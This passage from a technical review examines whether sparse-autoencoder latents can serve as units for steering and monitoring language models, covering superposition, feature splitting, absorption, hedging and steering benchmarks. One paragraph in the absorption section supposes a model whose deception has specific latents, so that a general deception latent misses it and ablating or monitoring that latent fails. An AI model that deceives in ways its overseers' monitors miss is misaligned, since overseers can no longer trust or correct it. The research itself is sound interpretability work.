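Pushing an activation along feature $i$'s direction $w_i$ shifts the reading of feature $j$ by the strength of the push times the cosine between $w_i$ and $w_j$. Later layers may read feature $j$ along a direction other than $w_j$, and the shift then depends on the cosine between that direction and $w_i$. A good choice of readouts can reduce this interference, but Shi and colleagues show that no set of linear readouts can eliminate it when there are more features than dimensions.

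The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and Google has published SAEs for it in several sizes, including 65,536 features. *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (2014) notes that two random directions in a space this large are very probably almost orthogonal. The cosine between them averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.02. But among 65,536 random directions, the largest cosine between a given direction and any other is typically a little under 0.1.

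Suppose every feature has a maximum activity of 1 and we steer one with $\alpha = 5$, the strength that Templeton and colleagues used for transit infrastructure. A typical neighbour shifts by 0.1, and the most affected one by about 0.45. Roughly 540 features rise by more than 0.25, and about as many fall by more than 0.25.

A better arrangement could spread the overlap more evenly but hardly reduce the total. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit for the sum of all squared cosines, and random directions are within 4% of it. Each feature in this example has a dimensionality of about 1/29.

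Random overlap is probably not the main cause of steering's side effects. The average cosine between random directions, ignoring sign, is about 0.017, so a random direction tested against eight other features would have a selectivity of about 7.5. The mean selectivities that Mueller and colleagues measured are all below 1. The comparison is rough, because they measured log-odds at the final layer, but the gap is large. Either the directions they used overlap much more than random ones, or later layers link the concepts.

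### Why strong steering exposes the overlap

Even when overlap is common, the model can still work, partly because few features are active at once and later layers can filter out weak readings. In the toy model, the ReLU and a negative bias remove small amounts of interference, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the ReLU essential for this reason.

Suppose that 20 of the 65,536 features are active, each at 1, and that a reading below 0.5 has no effect on later layers. The interference on an inactive feature then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20/2304}$, or 0.09. The threshold is more than five standard deviations from zero, so there is less than a 1% chance that any inactive feature crosses it. If one more feature is then steered to five times its maximum, about 11 inactive features cross the threshold. At ten times the maximum, the strength used in the Golden Gate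 Bridge demonstration, about 930 do, so doubling the steering strength produces about 80 times as many false readings. Side effects that are negligible in a test with mild steering may therefore be severe at the strength used in practice.

The threshold also does not protect features that are already active. If such a feature overlaps negatively with the steered direction, the push immediately weakens its reading.

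Steering also changes how often a feature is active. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the expected interference depends on both the overlap and how often the interfering feature is present. A feature that occurs on one token in a thousand can overlap heavily with others and still cause very little interference on average during training. Steering with it turns it on at every token, so its rarity no longer limits the interference.

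A researcher who wants to protect a known list of concepts can remove the steering vector's component along each of their directions. With 200 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, this removes little of the vector, which keeps about 91% of its squared length. Protecting all 65,535 other features this way would leave nothing of the vector, because their directions together span the whole space. Under superposition, a researcher therefore can't change one feature and nothing else, but can change one feature and leave a few hundred others alone, provided someone has listed them and found their directions.

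### Related concepts overlap more

The directions of real features aren't random, because they depend on which features occur together. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that always occurred together were at right angles if there was room and pointed in similar directions if there wasn't. With even less room, they merged into a single direction.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues repeated the exercise with real text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). They trained an autoencoder to compress records of which words, out of 10,000, occur in each passage of Wikipedia. When they used few dimensions or penalised large weights, words with related meanings formed clusters. The months formed a circle, as they do in real language models.

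This kind of overlap can help the network. "December" overlaps with "Christmas", and since the two words often occur together, the interference lets the network reconstruct "Christmas" more accurately. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only input, but did better in 81% of the samples that contained the word. Prieto and colleagues caution that their setup is deliberately simple and lacks much of the richness of a language model's representations.

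If language models behave similarly, the side effects of steering will fall mostly on related concepts and be larger than the random case suggests. Some of these effects are welcome, since a text steered towards Christmas should probably mention December more often. They are a problem when two concepts occur together in the training data but people want to control them separately, like gender and profession in the classifier of Marks and colleagues. The Beatles result also suggests that if the model depends on neighbouring features to represent a concept, a push along the concept's own direction may be too weak to produce it.

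### Latents that can steer but not monitor

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so it is hard to tell whether an SAE has found them. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, avoided this problem by training SAEs on a toy model like that of Elhage and colleagues, where the features are known. The toy model had eight dimensions for 32 features, each of which was zero 95% of the time. It represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten.

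Bal compared two SAEs, each with 128 latents. Both keep only the $k$ most active latents on each input and set the rest to zero. The good one had $k = 4$, and the other, with $k = 13$, was deliberately poor. For each of the 22 features, Bal found the latent whose decoder direction had the highest absolute cosine with the true direction, and counted the feature as recovered if that value was at least 0.90. Bal then switched on each feature by itself in 500 inputs and ablated the matching latent. If the latent never fired on those inputs, ablating it changed nothing, and Bal calls it causally inert.

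In the original runs, 17 of the 22 matched latents were inert in the degraded SAE, compared with 2 of 22 in the good one. The abstract describes the 17 as 77% of the features that passed the cosine test, and Shi and colleagues repeat this. The description seems to be mistaken, because the 77% is a share of all the matches, including many bad ones. Bal's text identifies only one of the 17 as having passed, with a cosine of 0.92, and on average only 11% of the features passed in SAEs with $k = 13$.

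A later run, with all sources of randomness fixed, gives a fairer comparison:

| | Good SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Features that passed the cosine test | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Of these, causally inert | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |

The number of features that passed in the degraded SAE was very different from before, even with the same settings, so none of these rates should be taken as typical.

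The explanation of the inert latents is more useful than their number. Their cosines were between 0.986 and 0.9998, so they were not near misses. All five involved antipodal pairs. In the good SAE, for example, features 1 and 8 pointed in opposite directions, and the same latent was the best match for both. It fired every time feature 1 was present and never for feature 8, because that would have required a negative activity, which the ReLU turns into zero. (Feature absorption also leaves latents silent when their concept is present, but for a different reason.)

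A researcher can set a latent to a negative value, even though the SAE itself can't. When Bal did this, feature 8's output rose 310 times as much as the average change in the other features. With 31 other features, that is a selectivity of about 10. The same latent was therefore very good for steering feature 8 but useless for monitoring it. Anyone who tried to suppress feature 1 by pushing its latent below zero would turn on feature 8.

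The matching method may explain part of the problem. Because Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, the matching would have missed a second latent that pointed the right way but had a slightly lower cosine. Such a latent is possible with 128 latents for 22 features, and Sun and colleagues found pairs of latents pointing in opposite directions in real SAEs. If there was a second latent, it could still be used to monitor feature 8, but a high cosine would remain poor evidence that the chosen latent fires when it should.

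Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. The true directions in GPT-2 small are unknown, so Bal estimated them from the average difference between the two sets of prompts and lowered the threshold for a match to a cosine of 0.5. Only 7 concepts met it, and 1 of the 7 latents was inert. In the median case, steering moved the target concept's words 2.2 times as much as it moved other concepts' words on average, far below the ratios in the toy model. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

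One inert latent out of seven, from a single layer of a small, old model, is very little evidence of how common the problem is. The toy results also come from one training run for each SAE, and Bal tested each feature on inputs where no other feature was active. The toy results do show that a latent can align almost perfectly with a feature and still fail to detect it.

### Storage or relations?

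The overlap discussed so far is a by-product of compression, where concepts share space because the model has too few dimensions. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) argues that shared neurons also compute how concepts combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy with "birthday" but anxiety with "diagnosis". On this view, a neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" may be computing something about the pair, such as "fashionable".

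To test this, Claflin trained an SAE on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and paired it with a component that combines latents, partly by adding them and partly by multiplying them. Together they had a reconstruction error 41% lower than an ordinary SAE's. This is weaker support than it looks, because most of the benefit came from the additive part. When Claflin put the reconstructions back into the model, the additive part alone reduced the distortion of the model's predictions by 50.9%, and both parts together reduced it by 51.9%. Claflin acknowledges that a much larger SAE might also learn some of those additive combinations.

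More direct evidence comes from an intervention in which Claflin clamped one unit of the combining component and measured the scores of words that were formal or casual, and emotional or neutral. The effect of emotion depended on formality ($p = 0.027$), as expected if the unit relates the two. However, Claflin chose this unit from 7,500 because it was especially sensitive to those properties, and a single result of this strength is weak support for a general theory.

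Neurons can also serve several features without representing relations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 neurons to compute a separate function of each of 100 features. Each feature came to use its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's pattern of activity onto the neurons of another, the output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. Although every neuron was shared, the right combination of neurons still gave separate control. However, unlike language, which has many relations, this task gave the network none to compute.

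*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share a subspace because the relations between them matter. Both kinds of sharing could exist in one model.

If overlap is only a way of storing features, pushing one feature shifts each of the other readings by a fixed amount, and a researcher who knows the overlaps can cancel the shifts that matter. No fixed correction will work if shared units carry relations between concepts, because the effect of moving one concept then depends on which others are active, as in the formality example with $B = b + ab$.

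Moving two latents separately and then together should help to distinguish the two cases, because storage predicts that the shifts add up. But the shifts have to be measured before the next threshold. If readings below 0.5 have no effect on later layers, two pushes that each raise the same reading by 0.3 do nothing separately but affect those layers together, and storage alone then looks like a relation.

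## Feature splitting and absorption: whether one unit is one concept

Premise 2 of the argument from reading to control is that an SAE gives each concept exactly one latent. This could be false even if every concept had its own direction, at right angles to all the others. If it is false, a researcher who changes one latent may change only part of the concept on its label, or several concepts at once.

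### One concept, several latents

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues tested this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) with an unambiguous concept, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few completed examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", and used Google's SAEs to study the activations at the word itself (here, "dog").

In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, no single latent stood for "starts with L". Latent 7112 was active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues had noticed when they compared small dictionaries with larger ones.

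To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues trained probes limited to $k$ latents, increasing $k$ by one each time. They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds), and counted any increase of more than 0.03 as a split. For "L", the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one raised it by less than 0.01. For "N", which had not split, each extra latent added less than 0.01. They found more splits in sparser SAEs.

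They don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because both halves are easy to recognise and some tasks need the finer distinction. For control, it is a problem if the researcher knows about only one half. Ablating latent 7112 does not affect the word "LIFT", where latent 7657 is still active. Ablating both would work, but finding both took a labelled set of words. The low completeness that Mueller and colleagues measured suggests that the letter L is not unusual.

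A split can also leave no general latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of "punctuation marks" splitting into commas, periods and question marks, even though the general category may be what matters for the model's behaviour.

### Larger dictionaries find more, but also combine more

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether splitting stops once the dictionary is large enough to hold all of the model's features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. Their main test used eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents.

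SAE stitching tests completeness by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and the insertion duplicates it. Testing every combination would take too long, but comparing decoder directions predicts the result fairly well. A latent is treated as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE.

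By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. Differences between training runs can't explain most of the novelty, because only 6% of latents were novel between SAEs of the same size. Inserting all 657 into the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is 18% lower than the smaller one's, so roughly half of its advantage comes from new information and the rest from describing the old information in finer detail.

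One way to test whether SAE latents are atomic is to train a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first instead of on the model's activations. One such meta-SAE was trained to reconstruct 49,152 directions from 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 latents, a language model was given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick the correct latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

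This is good evidence that many latents are compounds, but it does not show that their parts fully account for them. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The four wrong answers were also latents chosen at random, so a rough description would often have been enough to identify the right one.

Compound latents arise because SAE training penalizes every active latent. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the same square with one. *Tree SAE* (2026) notes that the reconstruction can be equally good either way.

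This change makes it harder to control one concept separately. A researcher can remove "blue" by ablating one latent when there are six, but has to ablate three when there are nine, and ablating each of those also removes a shape. Similarly, adding the "blue square" direction to strengthen "blue" also strengthens "square".

Leask and colleagues ran a similar experiment on real text, ablating up to 50 latents chosen for one class of text. They scored the SAE higher if a probe for that class lost accuracy while probes for other classes did not. On two datasets, the score tended to fall as the dictionary grew, though not at every step, so adding latents does not reliably give cleaner control.

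### Concepts that form curves

For some concepts there may be no right number of latents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts whose values follow one another, such as temperatures, years and days of the week. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the activations for such a concept lie along a low-dimensional curved structure called a manifold. The days of the week form a loop. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's answers changed smoothly, so the model seems to use the curve.

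An SAE could represent the loop with a few latents that span the flat space containing it and are active for every day, or with many latents that each cover one stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE and found a mixture they call dilution, in which many partly redundant latents cover overlapping stretches. The reconstruction of a curve kept improving as they added latents, well beyond the number of dimensions the curve needs. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the final digit, so they were active once every ten years, and others represented the decade.

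Changing one latent alone does not move an activation along the curve. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, and each day's latent points from the centre to that day. Adding Thursday's direction at full strength to a Wednesday activation gives a point halfway between the two days in angle and 1.8 times as far from the centre as any real day. To reach Thursday, the researcher also has to turn Wednesday's latent down. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with single latents is often brittle because it pushes the activation off the manifold, to points that ordinary text never produces.

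### Absorption in a model with four features

Feature absorption is harder to notice than splitting. A latent seems to represent a general concept but fails to activate in certain cases because a more specific latent represents the concept in those cases.

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy model. Its four features had orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space, so there was no superposition. Feature 0 was present in 25% of the inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all four perfectly.

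They then made a single change, so that feature 1 occurred only when feature 0 did, just as a word can be "short" only if it starts with S. Latent 0 still had the right decoder direction, but it now fired only when feature 0 was present without feature 1. The direction of latent 1 became the sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents were as good as before.

The sparsity penalty explains this. Let $u$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v$ the direction for "short", both of length 1. The activation is $u$ on a word like "sun" and $u + v$ on "short". Now consider a family of SAEs in which the "short" latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the letter. Its decoder direction is $v + \delta u$, and on the word "short" the letter latent's activity falls from 1 to $1 - \delta$. The reconstruction of "short" is then

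$$(1-\delta)\,u + (v + \delta u) = u + v$$

The reconstruction is perfect whatever $\delta$ is. But the total activity on "short" is $(1-\delta) + 1 = 2 - \delta$, so the penalty is lowest at $\delta = 1$, when the letter latent does not activate on "short". "Sun" is unaffected. The conclusion is the same if each activation is weighted by the length of its decoder direction, as Templeton and colleagues do. The penalty on "short" is then $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls, from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to about 1.41 at $\delta = 1$.

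With full absorption, the possible interventions have these effects:

| Intervention | On "sun" | On "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the "starts with S" latent | Removes the letter | No effect |
| Ablate the "short" latent | No effect | Removes the word and the letter |
| Add the "starts with S" direction | Strengthens the letter | Strengthens the letter |
| Add the "short" direction | Adds the word, strengthens the letter | Strengthens both |

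Absorption therefore doesn't interfere with amplifying the general concept, because the general latent's direction still represents only that concept. But ablating the general latent doesn't suppress the concept in the exceptions, and steering with the specific latent also changes the general concept. Subtracting the activation's component along $u$, instead of ablating the latent, would remove the letter from both words, though less selectively in a real model.

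Few concepts imply each other as strictly as in this example, but absorption can also occur when the implication has exceptions. When Chanin and colleagues let feature 1 occur without feature 0 in 5% of cases, latent 0 still had an activation of only 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1 when feature 0 was present alone. They call this partial absorption. It also appeared in an SAE that has no sparsity penalty and instead keeps a fixed average number of latents active per input, since absorption allows another latent to be active.

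### Absorption in real SAEs

In one of the SAEs for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 looks like a good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word and a probe detects the S in the activation. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it adds a similar amount to the activation along the probe's direction.

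Chanin and colleagues then checked which latent the model depends on. They ablated each latent in turn at the word "short" and measured the change in the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the other letters. Ablating latent 1085, the "short" latent, lowered this by more than 6, and no other latent came near 0.5. They then removed the component along the probe from latent 1085's direction and ablated only the remainder, which had no significant effect. So the model uses the small letter component of the "short" latent to identify S as the word's first letter.

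To measure how common absorption is, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which no latent for the correct letter was active. They counted a word as a case of absorption if a different latent overlapped with the probe and had an ablation effect at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified words that met these conditions. They tested hundreds of SAEs, including some they had trained for two other small models, and found absorption in every one. The rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries and showed no clear pattern across layers.

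Absorption is probably more extensive than measured, because the measure does not count partial absorption or cases where several latents share the letter. The measure also does not work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating anything at the word has little effect.

Changing the sparsity doesn't solve the problem. The sparsest SAEs tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, the least sparse ones tended to have the reverse, and none did as well as a simple probe.

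Chanin and colleagues also tried to control the model's answer by setting the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and the latent for another letter to its usual level. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, these edits often made the model give the new letter, but the averages hid large differences between words. The answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing, but there may be other causes.

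The same gap could be dangerous in a latent for deception. If certain kinds of deception have their own latents, the general latent may not fire on them, and ablating it would then leave those kinds of deception in place. The usual way of labelling latents would not reveal this, because it relies on texts where the latent fires.

A general latent can also take the place of specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when this saves an SAE more than it costs. Suppose an activation contains $k$ related concepts, such as kinds of fruit, each made up of a shared direction and a distinct part of length $\alpha$. If every active latent costs $\lambda$, then a single latent for the whole family is cheaper than $k$ separate ones when

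$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

This never happens with one fruit present, but with two it happens when $\lambda$ is at least $2\alpha^2$, so concepts that differ little from their relatives are the most likely to lose their own latents. A researcher can then steer towards fruit in general but has no latent for steering apples separately from bananas. This is also called absorption, though it runs in the opposite direction from the case of "short".

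### Hedging in dictionaries that are too small

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but small dictionaries have a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, it mixes some of one into the latent for the other.

In their simplest example, the SAE has one latent for two features. The general one, with direction $u$, is present in 25% of inputs, and the specific one, with direction $v$, in a fifth of those. Ideally the latent would represent $u$ and ignore $v$. But suppose it points along $u + tv$. Leaving aside the sparsity penalty and constant terms, the average squared error is

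$$0.30 - \frac{0.25 + 0.10\,t + 0.05\,t^2}{1 + t^2}$$

At $t = 0$ this is 0.05, and it falls to a minimum of about 0.038 at $t \approx 0.24$. The trained SAE came very close to this minimum, with a latent that overlapped about a quarter as much with the specific feature as with the general one. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative component of the second. A stronger sparsity penalty prevented hedging in some cases where the features were only loosely correlated, but not in these two cases.

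Unlike absorption, hedging distorts the direction of the general latent. In this example, each unit of steering towards the general concept also adds a quarter of a unit of the specific one, which is a side effect for anyone who wants more of only the general concept.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued the training. If the old latents had been hedging, they should now lose the parts that belong to the new ones. The old decoder directions did shift more along the new ones than along random directions. In one case, the researchers added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheets linked in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in that direction responds to an HTML attribute that such links use. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still occurred in the largest they tested, which had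 65,536.

Any practical SAE seems unlikely to avoid this problem altogether, because most features are probably correlated with others, and Leask and colleagues' novel latents show that small dictionaries lack features that larger ones contain.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, aim to keep general concepts intact while the dictionary grows. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several nested dictionaries at once. Each must reconstruct the activation using only the first $m$ latents, and the loss is a sum over the sizes:

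$$\sum_{m} \left( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda S_m \right)$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty. To see why this discourages absorption, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. Its squared error on "short" is $1 + \delta^2$, so full absorption, where the general latent does not activate on "short", doubles the error from 1 to 2.

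Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B showed less absorption than ordinary SAEs and were better at erasing one concept without disturbing others, but their reconstruction was slightly worse. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, a summary of the same work, also reports mixed results when probes could use only a few latents and when language models wrote the labels.

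However, the inner dictionaries are small, which causes hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso note that hedging adds some of the specific feature to what makes the general latent fire, while absorption subtracts some. They therefore gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss so that the two effects would roughly cancel. With the right weight, a toy SAE recovered its features almost perfectly.

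On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs with each level weighted at about 0.75 times the next larger one did better than both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, including splitting and one test of removing a single concept. Heavier inner weights did better on another removal test, which should measure much the same thing, and the researchers could not explain why. They do not expect one setting to balance every latent, so the improvement is partial.

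### Groups of latents as units

Another response is to accept that a concept may have several latents and move them together. This requires a way to find the group.

Researchers commonly rank latents by how differently they behave on texts with and without the target property, then steer with the top $k$. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) replace some of these with neighbours of the highest-ranked latents, meaning latents with similar decoder directions, because splitting may have left useful parts of the concept with low scores.

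Most of the gains were small. The largest was in making Llama 2 7B's text less toxic, where one ranking method's success rate rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. On Gemma 2 2B, the same method's rate went from 73.77% to 73.79%. Similarity seems to matter, since replacing the neighbours with random latents from the same pool gave worse results than the original ranking.

It is less clear that the neighbours are pieces of a split concept. Some pairs look right, such as a latent for anger and its neighbour for profanity, with a cosine of 0.20. But the closest pairs in the examples make little sense, such as a latent for differing values in relationships and its neighbour for programming errors, with a cosine of 0.44. Bhalla and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to recover the latents that tile a curve. They could not find the groups for days, colours and temperatures by looking for latents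 with similar directions, but they could by looking at which latents fire together. This makes sense because latents for distant parts of a curve can point in quite different directions.

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) grouped latents by their joint activity. For each prompt, they took the five most active latents at every token and layer of Gemma 2 2B. They linked latents in neighbouring layers whose activity correlated above 0.9, and dropped any latent active on more than 1% of ordinary text. They treated each remaining connected set as a candidate unit.

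Some of these groups stand for a thing, such as China, and others for a relation, such as "capital city". When the researchers asked about China's language while ablating the China group and amplifying the Nigeria group, the model answered "English". They tried to change the thing, the relation or both:

| Units moved | Thing | Relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts, groups | 96% | 93% | 90% |
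| Country facts, single best latents | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Word translation, groups | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changes to verbs, groups | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Groups of latents did better than single latents, which supports the idea that these concepts are spread over several latents. But a group spans many layers, so using one also means intervening in more places, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right latents.

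The side effects followed the same pattern as the successes. When Deng and colleagues ablated the groups for one country fact, the model still answered questions about other country facts perfectly, and its accuracy on translations fell only to 93%. Ablating the groups for verbs lowered accuracy to 73% on country facts and 64% on translations. In a failure similar to the case of the "short" latent, steering towards the past tense of "sink" produced "sought" and "slid", which suggests that the group carried the letter S more than the verb.

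Deng and colleagues selected and sometimes merged these groups by hand, using different rules for different tasks, so the groups are not yet an automatic replacement for latents. The tests also covered only 29 countries and words. Still, the results show that premise 2 can fail for single latents while control works well, at least for concepts as definite as a country.

### Whether the right size depends on the task

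Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop looking for one correct dictionary and choose a size that suits the task. When they used single latents to classify texts from eight datasets, the effect of dictionary size varied by dataset. Chanin and colleagues' letter swaps worked better with SAEs of 16,000 latents than with SAEs of 65,000, although larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately.

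Choosing the level of detail to suit the task works well for splitting. Whether "starts with L" should be one latent or two depends on whether anyone wants to control capital letters separately. It works less well for absorption and hedging, because a latent with arbitrary exceptions, or with a quarter of another concept mixed in, is not at the right level of detail for any task.

Choosing a dictionary or group of latents by task also requires testing how well each candidate controls the model. If the task is to remove a concept, the test has to include texts where the concept is present but the latent does not activate. Finding those texts requires another method, such as a probe.

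## Detecting a concept and producing it

Premise 3 is that the unit that detects a concept also causes the model to use it. A latent could detect its concept perfectly and still not have this effect.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored latents separately on detecting a concept and producing it. They first multiplied a latent's decoder direction by the model's final matrix (the logit lens) and listed the 20 tokens with the highest scores. These are roughly the tokens the latent would promote if its direction went straight to the output.

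The input score compares this list, $\ell$, with the tokens that activate the latent. Arad and colleagues collected 20 to 100 sentences in which the latent fired strongly, and took the token with the strongest activation from each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens,

$$S_{in} = \frac{|T \cap \ell|}{|T|}$$

The output score requires an intervention. They gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplified the latent. They then found the token from $\ell$ that ranked highest in the model's predictions, and combined its rank $r$ with its probability $p$:

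$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

One latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

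The "primary" latent may be working normally, since "school" is a sensible word to write after "primary". Steering with it makes the model continue as if "primary" had just appeared, rather than write "primary" itself. The "hair" latent could also track something despite its input score of 0, because a latent that fires just before the word "hair" would get that score and still be a good predictor of the next word.

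Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Very few latents scored high on both. Even those tended to produce words that often appear with a given word instead of the word itself. For example, a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

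Latents with high output scores were better for steering. Short continuations contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from $\ell$ across all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 across those with output scores of at least 0.9. The average for latents from later layers was about 0.8, so depth explains part of the difference. The output score is a useful filter because it takes only one run of the model per latent. But it is a small steering trial, so the result mostly shows that one steering trial predicts another.

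### The AxBench benchmark

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the usual benchmark for comparing steering methods. It uses 500 concepts from the labels of Google's SAE latents for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For methods that need training, a language model wrote 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

In the steering test, the model answers everyday instructions while the researcher steers it towards a concept. Another language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($c$), follows the instruction ($i$) and reads fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

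$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Two ratings of 2 and one of 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0. Steering therefore has to produce the concept without ruining the answer. The benchmark does not check whether other concepts have changed.

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, compare their own method, FLAS, with earlier results. These are the scores at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with those of Arad and colleagues added:

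| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| FLAS, a network that moves activations in several steps | 1.185 |
| HyperSteer, a network that produces a vector for each concept | 1.091 |
| Prompting | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to produce the concept | 0.630 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning through small added matrices | 0.602 |
| SAE latents with output scores of at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 |
| DiffMean, the average difference between two sets of texts | 0.322 |
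| SAE latents, unfiltered (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 |
| SAE latents, unfiltered (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 |

Filtering improved the score by a factor of 1.9 over Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run, which scored 0.293. They describe the improvement as nearly threefold because they compare it with the 0.191 that Wu and colleagues reported. At layer 31, filtering made much less difference, raising the score from 0.387 to 0.470. Filtering also removes the concepts whose latents have low output scores, whereas the score for prompting covers every concept. It identifies which latents are worth steering with, but doesn't help with the concepts it removes.

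DiffMean, which doesn't use an SAE, provides evidence against premise 3, because the best direction for detecting a concept is evidently not the best one for steering towards it. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects concepts, and methods such as DiffMean did best. DiffMean's steering score, however, is about half that of ReFT-r1, which also uses a single direction but trains it partly on producing the concept.

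The newest methods outperform prompting, though on small models from 2024. FLAS also beat prompting on concepts absent from its training data, scoring 1.113 to 1.091 on the 9B model and 1.015 to 0.762 on the 2B model. FLAS uses a network, with 255 million parameters for the 9B model, that takes a description of the concept and chooses a different steering adjustment for each token. It therefore does not need to find a unit that represents the concept.

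A fixed direction may also fail because ordinary steering applies it equally at every token. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared a model's activations with and without a prompt that asks for a trait such as sycophancy. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The paper's method keeps one direction but learns how strongly to apply it at each token, and it compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. A latent could therefore have a useful direction and still score badly with ordinary steering.

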